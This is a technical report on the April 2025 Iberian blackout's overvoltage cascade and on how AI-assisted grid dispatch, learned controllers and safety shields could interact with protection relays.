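In Virginia, high voltage after one group of data centres disconnected may have caused a second group to disconnect. A similar cycle among power stations blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal in about 90 seconds on 28 April 2025. Operators' calculations that morning had shown the grid to be N-1 secure, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Line relays had no short circuit to clear. Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) and the relays that separate Spain from France both operated, but the grid still collapsed.

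ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises the conclusions of a 49-member expert panel, which found a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid cuts in output and generator disconnections in Spain. No report on the blackout attributes it to AI.

### Oscillations and the measures against them

Voltage on Spain's 400-kilovolt (kV) grid had been unsteady for days before the blackout. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, describes a rise of about 20 kV in under two minutes on 22 April. Voltage passed 440 kV in places, and some large customers disconnected.

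Spain relied mainly on conventional power stations to correct such changes, because its rules did not require wind and solar plants to regulate voltage. La Moncloa's *Council of Ministers* (2025), a government summary, reports that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, scheduled ten thermal power stations to do this on 28 April. A unit in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that the operator replaced the unit overnight but decided that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day. EPRI says this left fewer large voltage-controlling generators online than at any other time in 2025.

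At 12:03, voltage and power flows began to oscillate at about 0.6 Hz and continued to do so for almost five minutes. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) traces the oscillation to a solar plant in Badajoz province, probably because of a fault in its controls. A slower oscillation of 0.2 Hz began at 12:19, with Iberian generators swinging against those in eastern Europe. Voltage dropped as low as 375 kV in both episodes.

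Operators followed an agreed protocol to reconnect 400-kilovolt lines, cut exports to France and Portugal, and set the direct-current link to France to a constant 1,000 MW. They also disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because voltage was low at the time. The oscillations died away, but these measures left the grid prone to high voltage.

A line's capacitance produces reactive power and its inductance absorbs it:

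net reactive power produced = B × V² − X × I²

Here V is voltage, I is current, and B and X are constants for the line. Suppose each term is 100 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power). If the current halves, the line still produces 100 Mvar but absorbs only 25, so it feeds 75 Mvar into the grid. Reconnecting lines (ten, according to Bialek's *Iberian blackout*) therefore added new sources of reactive power and reduced the current in each line already connected. Cutting exports reduced the current further.

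The way operators cut exports made this worse. They accepted the cheapest offers to reduce output from anywhere in the country, and most came from solar plants in the south. Power from the south crosses more lines on its way to France, so reducing it unloaded more of the grid. The solar plants also absorbed less reactive power as their output fell.

Voltage rose from 12:22, and operators began to reconnect reactors. They also asked a gas-fired power station in Andalusia to start, but it could not be ready before 14:00. EPRI points out that hydroelectric plants can start much faster, and that the public reports do not explain why operators left them out.

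### From the first trip to the collapse

At 12:30 all transmission voltages were still within Spain's permitted range of 375 to 435 kV. The table combines the timings from Red Eléctrica and Gouverneur with the generation losses in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

| Time | What happened | Voltage or frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW, and small generators on local networks lost roughly another 430 to 525 MW | Voltage rising steadily |
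| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW | 417.9 kV before, 424 kV after |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz tripped, disconnecting 727 MW | 430 to 434 kV at the last reading |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces tripped, disconnecting at least 928 MW | Above 435 kV |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia lost synchronism with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding began | Frequency falling |
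| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to Morocco and France tripped | 48.46 Hz when the French lines tripped |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stopped and the grid collapsed | Below 47.8 Hz |

By 12:33:18, Spain had lost more than 2,500 MW of generation. Portugal had lost none, but it blacked out along with Spain. Imports from France had jumped to 3,807 MW to fill the gap, and the connection could not keep the Iberian and French grids synchronized.

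The record of the trips is incomplete. The fall in frequency suggests that those between 12:33:17 and 12:33:18 removed more than 1,100 MW, not 928 MW, and the panel could not establish what caused most of them, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. Some plant owners told investigators that they do not record such trips, according to Miguel de Simón Martín, an electrical engineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators*.

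### Why each trip raised the voltage

Spain's wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which ties a plant's reactive power to its active power. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, write the relationship as

Q = P × tan(arccos(power factor))

where P is active power and Q is the reactive power that the plant absorbs. At a power factor of 0.98, Q is about 20% of P. When the large renewable plants reduced their output by 500 MW before the first trip, they stopped absorbing about 100 Mvar, just as voltage was already rising. A plant that regulates voltage would have done the opposite and absorbed more.

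When a plant trips, it immediately stops absorbing reactive power. The Granada installation had been absorbing 165 Mvar, more than twice what a power factor of 0.98 would imply, presumably because its transformers and lines absorbed some too. When it tripped, nearby voltage rose by about 6 kV. The loss of 355 MW in the south also reduced the load on the lines running north, so they produced more net reactive power. Both effects raised voltage at the remaining plants until the next overvoltage relays operated, and those trips raised voltage again.

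The transformer at Granada tripped on overvoltage although the grid voltage there, 417.9 kV, was well within the limit. Its relay responded to the voltage on the plant's side, nominally 220 kV. A transformer changes voltage in a fixed ratio until its tap changer, a mechanical switch, selects a different one. If the ratio gave 232 kV when the grid was at 395 kV during the oscillations, it would give 245.5 kV at 418 kV, just above the normal limit of 245 kV. EPRI puts the usual delay before a first tap change at 10 to 60 seconds, while grid voltage at some points rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds. Red Eléctrica infers that the tap changers were too slow, but it had no measurements from inside the plant to prove it.

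This gap between the two sides of a transformer also explains how the grid could pass its security checks. The energy management system (EMS) monitors transmission voltages. Albustami and Taha point out that ordinary contingency analysis calculates the steady state after equipment is lost, but doesn't check the settings of overvoltage relays inside plants. It could therefore show every voltage below 435 kV while several plants were about to trip.

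They propose estimating the voltage at each relay over the time the relay takes to operate. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, their method flagged every event that caused a further trip within that time, and it never classed a plant as safe that then tripped within that time. On a real grid, the method would need relay settings and measurements that owners may not share. It can put bounds on missing data, but if the data are poor enough, it can only class a plant's safety as uncertain.

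More inertia would have made little difference. Red Eléctrica argues that it would have slowed the fall in frequency slightly without stopping the trips, which is convincing because the trips began when frequency was still normal.

### Load shedding that raised voltage

Automatic load shedding began at 49.5 Hz with hydroelectric pumps, since European rules put storage ahead of customers:

| Frequency | Load disconnected |
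|---|---|
| 49.5 Hz | About 2,000 MW of pumps |
| 49.3 Hz | Another 588 MW of pumps |
| 49.0 Hz and below | Customers, including about 1,402 MW connected directly to the transmission grid |

Red Eléctrica found that every load-shedding device on the transmission grid operated at the right frequency and within the required time. The ENTSO-E panel agreed, according to Albustami and Taha. The local networks are harder to assess because distribution companies did not report how much load they shed at each stage and when.

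The pumps and transmission customers alone came to almost 4,000 MW, more than the generation lost by 12:33:18. Shedding that much load would have done much to restore the balance in an ordinary shortage, but this one came from overvoltage, and shedding load raises voltage in two ways. Motors and other equipment stop absorbing reactive power, and the lines that supplied them absorb less of it because they carry less current. Losing the equipment probably raised voltage less around Madrid and Valencia, where local networks were already feeding reactive power into the transmission grid before the collapse.

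Until then, the high voltage had been worst in the south. Red Eléctrica says load shedding spread it across the country, mainly into the northern half. More generators tripped, so frequency kept falling and the relays disconnected more customers.

No choice of frequency thresholds would have solved this. A UFLS relay measures only frequency, and frequency really was too low. Blocking the relays while voltage was high would have left the generation shortage in place, and frequency would have fallen faster. The grid needed something to absorb reactive power as the relays shed load, but operators had to switch most of Spain's reactors by hand.

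The harm done by the shedding is harder to estimate. EPRI says only that it "may have exacerbated" the overvoltage, and the government's committee was similarly cautious, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. By the time the pumps disconnected, Spain had already lost over 2,500 MW and was falling out of step with France. Without load shedding, the collapse would probably still have happened, perhaps slightly later.

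### What the separation from France achieved

Relays at the French border detected the loss of synchronism and opened the remaining alternating-current lines at 12:33:21. In France, only a small area in the south-west briefly lost power, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. France and Morocco could then supply power to restart the Spanish grid. Full restoration took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

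The separation could not help Iberia itself, which lost its imports while its generators were still tripping. The direct-current link made the shortage worse, because its constant-power setting kept it sending 1,000 MW to France for about three more seconds. Operators had chosen that setting to damp the oscillations. Red Eléctrica says the link had no frequency control because RTE, the French operator, declined to activate it at the design stage.

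Protective relays could not have confined the blackout to southern Spain the way they confine a short circuit, which has a specific location and can be isolated by opening the nearest breakers. High voltage spreads through a meshed grid, and Red Eléctrica says engineers cannot coordinate overvoltage relays to disconnect just one region. They would not know in advance how much generation and load each side of the split would keep, so the part still running might collapse too.

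### Competing accounts of the failure

Red Eléctrica judged that protection on the transmission grid had performed correctly. Overvoltage relays there opened only two lines. One tripped because a voltage transformer gave a false reading, but Iberia was already losing synchronism by then. The other tripped when voltage exceeded 480 kV.

The operator put most of the blame on generators. It found that conventional power stations had absorbed less reactive power than required, that renewable plants had missed their required power factor in about 22% of cases, and that several plants had tripped at voltages they were required to withstand. It counted these as successive failures, reaching "N-12", to argue that no grid could have survived them. The count is misleading because N-1 security concerns separate failures, and many of these trips were consequences of earlier ones. Because one loss could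 cause so many others, the grid had little security even before the first trip.

The expert panel did not assign liability, but it found weaknesses on both sides. Many generators' protection settings did not follow the applicable requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips broke the requirements, and that some relays tripped instantly on voltage measured away from the plant's connection point, which can disconnect a plant even when the grid voltage is acceptable.

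The panel also identified problems in how Spain ran its grid. At 12:32, only about 58% of its shunt reactor capacity was connected, and operators did not have time to switch in the rest. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400-kilovolt grid, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Plants had to withstand 440 kV for at least an hour, but that was only 5 kV, or about 1%, above the operating limit. Red Eléctrica says relay settings typically need a margin of more than 2% to allow for measurement errors.

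Even the failure of conventional power stations was partly due to inadequate rules. A station complied if its reactive power was right for 75% of each hour, so it could miss the target for 15 minutes and still pass, far longer than the 90 seconds in which the grid collapsed. The rule also set no required response speed and no financial penalty.

Power companies blamed the operator. A study for their association, aelēc, said the blackout was avoidable and that Red Eléctrica had kept too little capacity for voltage control, according to Strategic Energy (2025). Every party to the dispute has money or reputation at stake, so the best guide is the panel, which was led by experts from two unaffected operators. Its findings don't fully support either side. Bialek reports that Spain's regulator opened proceedings against both Red Eléctrica and power companies in April 2026.

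### Output that follows the price

An inverter-based plant can change its output within seconds. Red Eléctrica says this benefits each plant economically but not always the grid, because many solar plants change their schedules abruptly when market prices move. The resulting imbalance changes the flow to or from France before slower controls can respond. The change in flow alters how much reactive power the lines absorb, and plants operating at a fixed power factor change their own absorption at the same time.

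EPRI, whose clients were on the other side of the dispute, also reports that when prices turned negative on the morning of the blackout, some renewable plants across the country cut their output, then raised it again when prices recovered. Spain had introduced 15-minute trading intervals in its intraday market in March 2025, which gave plants more occasions to do this. Spain had no uniform limit on how fast plants could change their output. Denmark limits changes in output to between 1% and 20% of capacity per minute for each group of generators, so a full shutdown takes at least five minutes.

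Red Eléctrica proposes spreading schedule changes over a fixed ten minutes, instead of the 100 to 120 seconds that newer plants must take. The 500 MW reduction before the first trip took about 48 seconds. At a power factor of 0.98, it removed about 2 Mvar of absorption per second. Over ten minutes, the rate would have been about 0.17 Mvar per second, slow enough for tap changers to follow. The reports do not establish how much of the reduction was due to market prices and how much to the operator's instructions to cut exports.

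Longer ramps would solve only part of the problem. EPRI notes that on grids where renewable plants regulate voltage, fast changes in output mainly affect the balance between supply and demand. According to Bialek, Spain has since begun authorising renewable plants to control voltage.

### Defence plans for high voltage

The expert panel recommends modernising defence plans, which were built mainly around low frequency, to account for fast voltage changes. As cited in *The Race between Protection and Control* (2026), the panel found that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds and that only dynamic control could have limited the voltage rise. Dynamic control comes from generators, suitable direct-current links, or STATCOMs, which are electronic devices that supply or absorb reactive power within a fraction of a second. Spain had one STATCOM on its transmission grid, in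 the north.

A conventional remedial action scheme has few good options here. EPRI explains that tripping load or power stations tends to raise voltage further. A scheme could instead make batteries charge at full power or absorb reactive power, if they are in the right place. It could also deliberately black out the affected area to save the rest of the grid, which EPRI considers very risky.

Automatic switching of reactors is cheaper and better proven. France uses it on about half of its reactors and capacitors. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds and 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse. In Spain, 19 seconds passed between the Granada and Badajoz trips, long enough for a local controller to connect a reactor. Whether that would have been enough depends on how much spare capacity was near Badajoz.

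The panel called the Iberian blackout the first of its kind in Europe, and another followed within weeks. In May 2025, high voltage at night tripped transformers in North Macedonia and blacked out the country. ENTSO-E's investigation also found that overvoltage caused that blackout, Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026.

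## How AI-driven dispatch changes the margins that protection relies on

The security checks on Spain's grid before the blackout did not include the relay settings inside power stations. AI-driven dispatch, in which a learned model makes or recommends dispatch or switching decisions, could move other grids closer to limits that their software also omits. As of late 2026, however, operators mostly use learned models to forecast and advise, and people usually approve the resulting actions.

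### What operators use in late 2026

Forecasting is the best-established use of AI. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes tools that predict how much energy batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The shortest forecasts cover the next two hours in five-minute steps. PJM uses AI to review applications from new power plants and sees further uses in outage planning, forecasting and operator training. Its chief strategy officer wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026), "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid."

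Several Chinese cities use learned models to advise dispatchers. In Hangzhou, which has 505 substations, software called Guangqing suggests how to move load away from a substation nearing overload. Dispatchers still issue the orders themselves, but at least half an hour sooner than when they worked out the plan by hand, according to *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员* (张, 张 and 张, 2026). At a 10-gigawatt complex of hydroelectric, wind and solar plants on the Yalong River, a model drafts several schedules within minutes, and staff make the final choice (新华社, *给千万千瓦级清洁能源基地配上AI“指挥官”*, 2026).

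Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing, has been testing a dispatch agent since February 2026. Each instruction must pass a rule check and get a dispatcher's confirmation (李, *雄安有个“电力智能管家”*, 2026). In Shenzhen, a model called Lingxi checks switching orders in just over ten seconds, which used to take a dispatcher about 30 minutes. With its help, restoring 10-kilovolt circuits after faults takes 1.5 minutes on average (科技日报, *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年*, 2026).

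A learned model could also approximate optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest dispatch within the grid's limits. A neural network trained on many solved cases could estimate the answer to a new one much faster than a solver. ERCOT lists this only as a potential use. Its present calculation is so slow that ERCOT has to limit the scope of real-time studies.

The closest example of closed-loop control, in which a model acts on the grid directly, is a pilot on a distribution network in Xinchang County, eastern China. On 12 June 2026, solar output surged and power began to flow backwards. An agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) ordered hydroelectric units to stop and rearranged two 35-kilovolt and three 10-kilovolt lines. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) does not mention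 whether a dispatcher approved the commands.

None of these American and Chinese operators has described a learned controller that dispatches or switches a transmission grid unattended, though such systems may exist unpublicised or in other countries. China is funding work on AI that does more than advise. On 1 December 2026, its energy regulator listed 93 AI pilot projects, including a control hub for very large cities that covers every step from sensing to control (徐 and 张 (2026), in *国网浙江电力6个项目入选国家能源局“人工智能+”能源试点项目清单*).

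### Margins that the software does not price

The Hangzhou company says that Guangqing raised the city's supply capability by 18.2%. It has not explained how it measured the increase, but getting more capability from the same lines and transformers usually means running some of them closer to their ratings.

Even a better forecast can reduce a margin. Suppose a set of lines has a transfer limit of 1,000 MW, and errors in the forecast flow have a standard deviation of 40 MW. If operators schedule 920 MW, the flow exceeds the limit about 2% of the time. If a learned forecast halves the errors, they can schedule 960 MW with the same 2% risk.

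The effect on protection depends on where the relays would actually trip:

| Flow at which a relay would trip | Chance of reaching it, old forecast and 920 MW | Chance of reaching it, new forecast and 960 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 1,030 MW | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| 980 MW | 7% | 16% |

If the relay's trip level is above the modelled limit, the better forecast makes a trip less likely even though the lines carry more power. If the trip level is below the limit, for instance because a dynamic line rating has risen above it, a trip becomes more than twice as likely. The dispatch program would show the same 2% risk in both cases.

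### Small errors at a binding limit

A conventional solver can stop exactly at each limit in its model. A neural network that approximates the solver will usually land slightly above or below the limit. If its errors are equally likely in either direction, it violates a binding limit half the time. With five limits binding at once and independent errors, it would satisfy all five only about 3% of the time.

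Most of these violations would be small, and a line can usually carry 1% more than its thermal limit for a while. Exceeding a limit by 1% is more serious when it is a stability limit, or when a relay's trip level is just above the thermal limit. Engineers can aim below the limit, which gives up some of the savings, or have a conventional program check and correct the neural network's answer before anyone uses it.

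### Changing the network's layout

Dispatch software can open lines, or split a substation so that its lines connect to two separate busbars (the conductors that join lines together). *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) describes such switching as cheap because it uses existing breakers. The paper also notes that switching can affect flows and stability across the whole network, while changes in generation or load have more local effects.

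Switching can also upset the coordination of distance relays. Suppose the earlier 40-ohm line, whose relay has a zone 2 reach of 50 ohms, is followed by a line of only 9 ohms. A fault 8 ohms along the second line is beyond that line's own zone 1, which covers 7.2 ohms, so its zone 2 has to clear the fault after a few tenths of a second.

- **Before the split**, other lines at the substation between the two lines feed as much current into the fault as the first line does. This doubles the apparent impedance of the last 8 ohms, so the first line's relay measures 56 ohms and does not respond.
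- **After the split**, those other lines are on a separate busbar. The first line's relay measures 48 ohms, which is inside its zone 2. If both relays have the same delay, both lines trip.

Engineers can prevent this by giving the first relay a longer delay, if they know the software may split the substation. The Xiong'an agent scores its plans for moving load partly on how well they suit the protection, although 李 does not explain how it calculates that score.

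Software can also change a line's impedance without opening the line, using electronic devices connected in series with it. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances*, trained a controller to do this on a simplified model of Britain's grid with 54 buses (connection points) and 114 lines. They simulated the loss of each of 105 lines and measured how much the generators' speeds varied over the next ten seconds. The controller reduced this variation by about 53% on average, and five well-placed devices were enough for most of the benefit.

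The measure is squared, so a 53% reduction means the swings are roughly a third smaller. It also subtracts the average frequency, so it shows how much generators swing against each other but not the shared fall in frequency that triggers under-frequency load shedding (UFLS). The model holds every voltage constant and has no relays. On a real grid, if the controller cut the impedance of the 40-ohm line to 30 ohms, a zone 1 reach of 32 ohms could extend past the far end, and the relay could then trip without delay for a fault on the next line.

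### Many devices changing output together

Virtual power plants coordinate small devices such as car chargers, batteries and air conditioners. Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026) reports that those in China could adjust up to 20.4 GW by the end of June 2026, and describes plans for AI to schedule when connected cars charge and discharge. In Shenzhen, when Lingxi forecasts an overload, the control centre immediately asks virtual power plants to respond.

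This flexibility is useful in a shortage, but devices that follow the same price or forecast may all change their output within seconds of each other. A rough formula for the effect on voltage is

fractional change in voltage ≈ change in reactive power ÷ short-circuit level

The short-circuit level, in megavolt-amperes (MVA), measures how strongly the grid holds voltage at a given point. Suppose batteries in one area change their output by 300 MW at a fixed power factor of 0.98. Their reactive power then changes by about 61 Mvar. If the short-circuit level is 3,000 MVA, voltage moves by about 2%. If the schedule has also shut down nearby synchronous generators and halved the short-circuit level, voltage moves by about 4%. In Spain, the gap between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage that plants had to withstand for an hour was only about 1%.

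Voltage regulation and slower changes in output would help here, as in Spain. The dispatch program would need to limit how fast the whole group changes its output, because each device is small.

### Conditions that are rare in the training data

A year of five-minute records contains 105,120 samples. If low inertia, high transfers and a line outage coincide for only one hour a year, 12 of those samples cover the combination. A model could be wrong on all 12 and still have an accuracy of about 99.99%.

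Engineers can add simulated cases, but these include only the failures that someone has modelled. If simulations of Spain's grid left out the relays inside power stations, a model trained on them would have had no examples of the overvoltage trips. The climate scientist Chen Deliang, quoted in 经济参考报's *迎峰度夏迎来“AI调度员” “AI+能源”加速落地应用* (2026), considers giving reliable and explainable support in extreme conditions the biggest technical challenge for AI in dispatch. The same article reports that people in the industry expect staff to keep making the key decisions for a long time.

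### A rollout controller in the L2RPN competition

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of competitions in which software operates a simulated grid. The 2026 grid has 118 buses, 186 lines and 62 generators. The software acts every five minutes for a simulated week, while an opponent disconnects lines without warning. In each of three regions, the opponent tries this about every 32 hours, and the average outage lasts two hours.

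*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition entry that uses a method called a rollout. The controller generates possible actions, simulates the ten minutes after each one and chooses the action with the lowest cost. It kept the grid running for the full week in 189 of 208 final tests and scored 64.39 on a scale from −100 to 100. It made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds.

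The controller the team submitted has no learned decision rule. They had tried a learned model that suggested extra actions, but its benefit was too small to detect. A second model that ranked the actions did no better than a handwritten formula, and a third that chose actions directly performed worse after training than before. They also trained classifiers to predict whether the grid would survive later outages. These ranked a surviving case above a failing one only 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers stress that these results apply to the models and data they tried, not to learned control in general.

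Part of the controller's success came from a loophole in the rules. The opponent cannot disconnect a line in a region where one of its possible targets is already out of service, so the controller keeps one such line open in each region. In 764 local tests, this reduced outages from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed weeks from 679 to 706. Krame Kadurha and colleagues disclose the loophole and point out that a different attacker could exploit the lost redundancy. On a real grid, lightning can strike a line regardless of which others are open, so the controller would give up three healthy lines without gaining any protection.

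The tests also show that an approximate dispatch can do worse than no action when nobody checks it. One component, OptimCVXPY, is a conventional optimiser that ignores reactive power and changes in voltage. By itself it completed only 70 of the 764 weeks, compared with 152 when the software did nothing. Most of its failures came from changes in generation that the power stations could not deliver. But the full controller simulates each of OptimCVXPY's proposals before using it, and removing OptimCVXPY from that controller reduced the number of completed weeks from 706 to 631.

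### How Grid2Op represents protection

L2RPN runs on Grid2Op, a simulator that calculates steady flows and voltages once per step. In this competition, Grid2Op applies a single protection rule to every line. A line trips if its current stays above the thermal limit for more than three consecutive steps, or immediately if the current exceeds twice the limit.

| On a real grid | In the L2RPN simulation |
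|---|---|
| Distance relays respond to both voltage and current | Only current can trip a line |
| A short circuit draws fault current, which relays must detect and locate | The line simply drops out of the network |
| Frequency falls after a loss of generation and may trigger UFLS | Supply and demand balance at every step |
| Voltage can rise within seconds and trip power stations | Voltages are steady within each step, and none of them trips a power station |
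| Relays and remedial action schemes can operate wrongly | The overload rule always works, and there are no remedial action schemes |

This rule can be too lenient or too strict. At low voltage, the 100-ohm relay in the earlier loadability example would trip at 160% of its line's rating within one or two seconds, while Grid2Op would keep the line in service for at least 15 minutes. At 105% of the rating, a real relay would normally not trip, and operators would handle the overload, but Grid2Op would eventually trip the line.

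A controller built for this competition may therefore take the wrong risks on a real grid. The rollout controller's penalty for an overload grows up to fourfold as the line approaches its simulated trip. The penalty is lowest in the first five minutes, when a real distance relay would act.

Grid2Op also cannot represent a fast cascade. The Iberian collapse took about 90 seconds, less than a third of one simulated step. A high L2RPN score is good evidence that a controller can relieve overloaded lines, but no evidence that the relays would still work correctly with the layouts and schedules the controller chooses.

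### A safety shield for a learned controller

A safety shield is a separate program that checks each action a learned controller proposes and blocks the unsafe ones. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested one in Grid2Op. The controller could do nothing or open one line. The shield simulated the next step and, if the proposed action would load any line above 98% of its limit, substituted doing nothing.

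Malik disconnected a line on a small grid with 14 buses and let each controller run for up to 200 steps. In the hierarchical version, one layer chooses a goal for the network's layout and another carries it out. The results are averages over 20 runs:

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned controller | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Ordinary learned controller with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
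| Hierarchical controller with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield clearly helped, but it did not guarantee safety in the way Malik suggests. With the ordinary controller, peak loading averaged 114% even though the shield's threshold was 98%. An outage can overload a line before the controller acts, and doing nothing leaves the line overloaded.

The advantage also almost disappeared on a larger, 118-bus grid that the controllers had not trained on. The ordinary controller survived all 200 steps without a shield, and its peak loading was 88%, against 87% for the hierarchical controller with a safety filter. The paper still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures, so its results are best treated as preliminary.

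This shield checks only line loading. It would allow the substation split in the zone 2 example if every line stayed below 98% of its limit, because the coordination problem appears only when a fault occurs.

### The case for learned models

Several of these risks are not specific to AI. Conventional optimisers also run lines up to their limits, and the rollout controller exploited a loophole without any learned decision rule. Splitting a substation affects its relays in the same way whether a person, a solver or a neural network chooses the split. Two risks come more directly from learning. A learned model can slightly exceed limits that a solver would enforce, and it can behave unreliably in conditions with few training examples.

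Learned models could also help operators find dangers they currently miss. California's operator simulates about 2,200 single losses every five minutes. Those losses form about 2.4 million pairs, which would take nearly four days to simulate at the same rate. If a learned model could assess each pair in a tenth of a millisecond, all of them would take about four minutes, and conventional software could then study the worst few thousand in detail.

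Suppose 100 of those pairs are dangerous and the model finds 95. If operators previously checked none of them, they are much better off. But if they use the results to justify a higher transfer limit, the five missed pairs become more dangerous. The benefit to protection therefore depends on whether operators use the results to correct unsafe limits or mainly to raise cautious ones. It also depends on the model being good enough, and the weak classifiers in the L2RPN tests show that this isn't guaranteed.

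ERCOT suggests other uses that would help protection more directly. A machine-learning model that corrects its inertia forecasts could warn operators when frequency might fall too fast for UFLS. A model that traces the source of an oscillation might have identified the solar plant in Badajoz in time for Spanish operators to disconnect it.

Shenzhen's distribution control centre receives 20,000 to 30,000 signals a day. By filtering alarms, Lingxi has reduced the number of signals a dispatcher has to monitor from about 750 to fewer than 50. A shorter list makes an important alarm easier to notice. But if the model misclassified even 0.1% of the incoming signals, it would make 20 to 30 errors a day, and some of them could hide a real problem.

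Human approval catches some mistakes, but a dispatcher can judge a plan only on the information available. If the screen shows only line loadings and voltages, the dispatcher cannot tell that a new layout will make two relays trip together. Reviewing decisions afterwards may also be difficult. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) says most utilities could not reconstruct what information an AI system read, what it did and why.

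### Checking relays before changing the grid

*新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架* (朱, 2026) describes a framework for dispatch agents based on large language models, proposed by researchers at South China University of Technology and their partners. The framework requires checks of power flows, N-1 security and equipment limits, and lets a person take over. Those checks would catch many unsafe schedules, but a network layout can pass all of them and still leave relays uncoordinated.

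A shield could also simulate faults. The rollout controller chooses from a library of 907 substation layouts on a grid with 186 lines. Testing one fault on each line for every layout would take 168,702 simulations, or about half an hour if each took 10 milliseconds. Engineers could run them in advance and remove the layouts that cause trouble from the library.

But layouts at different substations can be in use at the same time, so checking them one by one is not enough. At the same speed, testing every pair would take about nine days on one processor, and testing every group of three would take more than seven years. Testing each proposed layout just before using it, with the grid in its present state, would be more practical. Testing one fault on each line would take about two seconds, so the shield could test many layouts in a five-minute dispatch cycle. It would also need the present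 settings of every relay, because a test based on old settings could approve a layout that makes the wrong line trip.

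## Data, communications and software shared by dispatch and protection

Dispatch software needs the current settings of every relay to test a new network layout against them. Collecting these settings adds another link between the control centre and devices that are supposed to work without it. Dispatch and protection often already share batteries, measurements, communication equipment and suppliers, so one failure can affect both.

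### What each device depends on

The table compares typical designs of four devices. Individual companies do some of these things differently.

| Component | Local overcurrent relay | Line differential relay | UFLS relay | Wide-area RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument transformers | Current, at one end | Current, at both ends | Voltage, in one substation | Several substations |
| Battery supply | One substation | Both ends | One substation | Every site |
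| Time signal | Only for records | Often, to align the two ends | Only for records | Often |
| Communications | Not needed to trip | Essential | Not needed to trip | Essential |
| Remote access to settings | Common | Common | Common | Common |
| EMS data | None | None | None | Sometimes, for arming |
| Vendor software | Relay firmware | Firmware at both ends, usually from one maker | Relay firmware | Controller, relays and communication equipment |

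The overcurrent and under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) relays come closest to being independent, because they need no communications or EMS data to trip. They do need the station battery to power the relay and the breaker's trip coil, because a nearby fault lowers the mains voltage just when the breaker has to open. The battery often also powers the equipment that reports to the control centre, so a battery failure can disable both the substation's protection and its means of reporting the problem.

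North American planners have to consider the failure of any protection component that has no duplicate. Hargrave's *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (2026), a presentation from February, lists these components as the relay, communications needed for normal fault clearing, the battery supply, and the control circuit that carries the trip signal to the breaker. Planners do not have to consider the failure of a single battery supply if the control centre receives alarms for both low voltage and an open circuit. Both alarms are needed because a charger can keep the voltage normal while a broken connection inside the battery stops it from delivering the current that trips a breaker.

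This exemption can save the cost of a second battery, but it relies on the control centre's alarms and on someone responding to them. FirstEnergy's alarms failed on the afternoon of the 2003 blackout.

Line differential relays need a working communication link, and many also use a clock signal from navigation satellites to align the readings from the two ends. The clock signal avoids errors from unequal communication delays, but interference with satellite reception could affect many lines at once. Relays usually detect a lost satellite signal and stop using the differential element. A wrong signal at only one end is more dangerous, because a 1-millisecond error makes the load current on a healthy line look partly like fault current.

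### A scheme that stays disarmed

A remedial action scheme (RAS) that takes its arming signal from the EMS can fail because of one bad reading. In the earlier example, two lines can each carry 1,000 MW alone, and the scheme trips up to 600 MW of generation if either line trips, so the transfer limit is 1,600 MW. Suppose the scheme arms when the EMS shows a combined flow above 1,000 MW.

At 14:00 the combined flow on the two lines is 950 MW. The data link from the substation fails, and the EMS keeps the last value. By 14:30 the actual flow is 1,500 MW, but the arming logic still uses 950 MW and leaves the scheme disarmed. Lightning then trips one line, and the other has to carry 1,500 MW, 50% above its limit. With no generation tripped, the second line could trip too or the generators could fall out of step, as if the scheme itself had failed.

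If the dispatch program uses the same reading, it would calculate 650 MW of spare capacity and could raise the flow further. Lowering the transfer limit to 1,000 MW whenever the scheme is disarmed, normally a good safeguard, would not help here because the 950 MW reading is also below that limit. A false reading from a faulty meter or an intruder would have the same effect.

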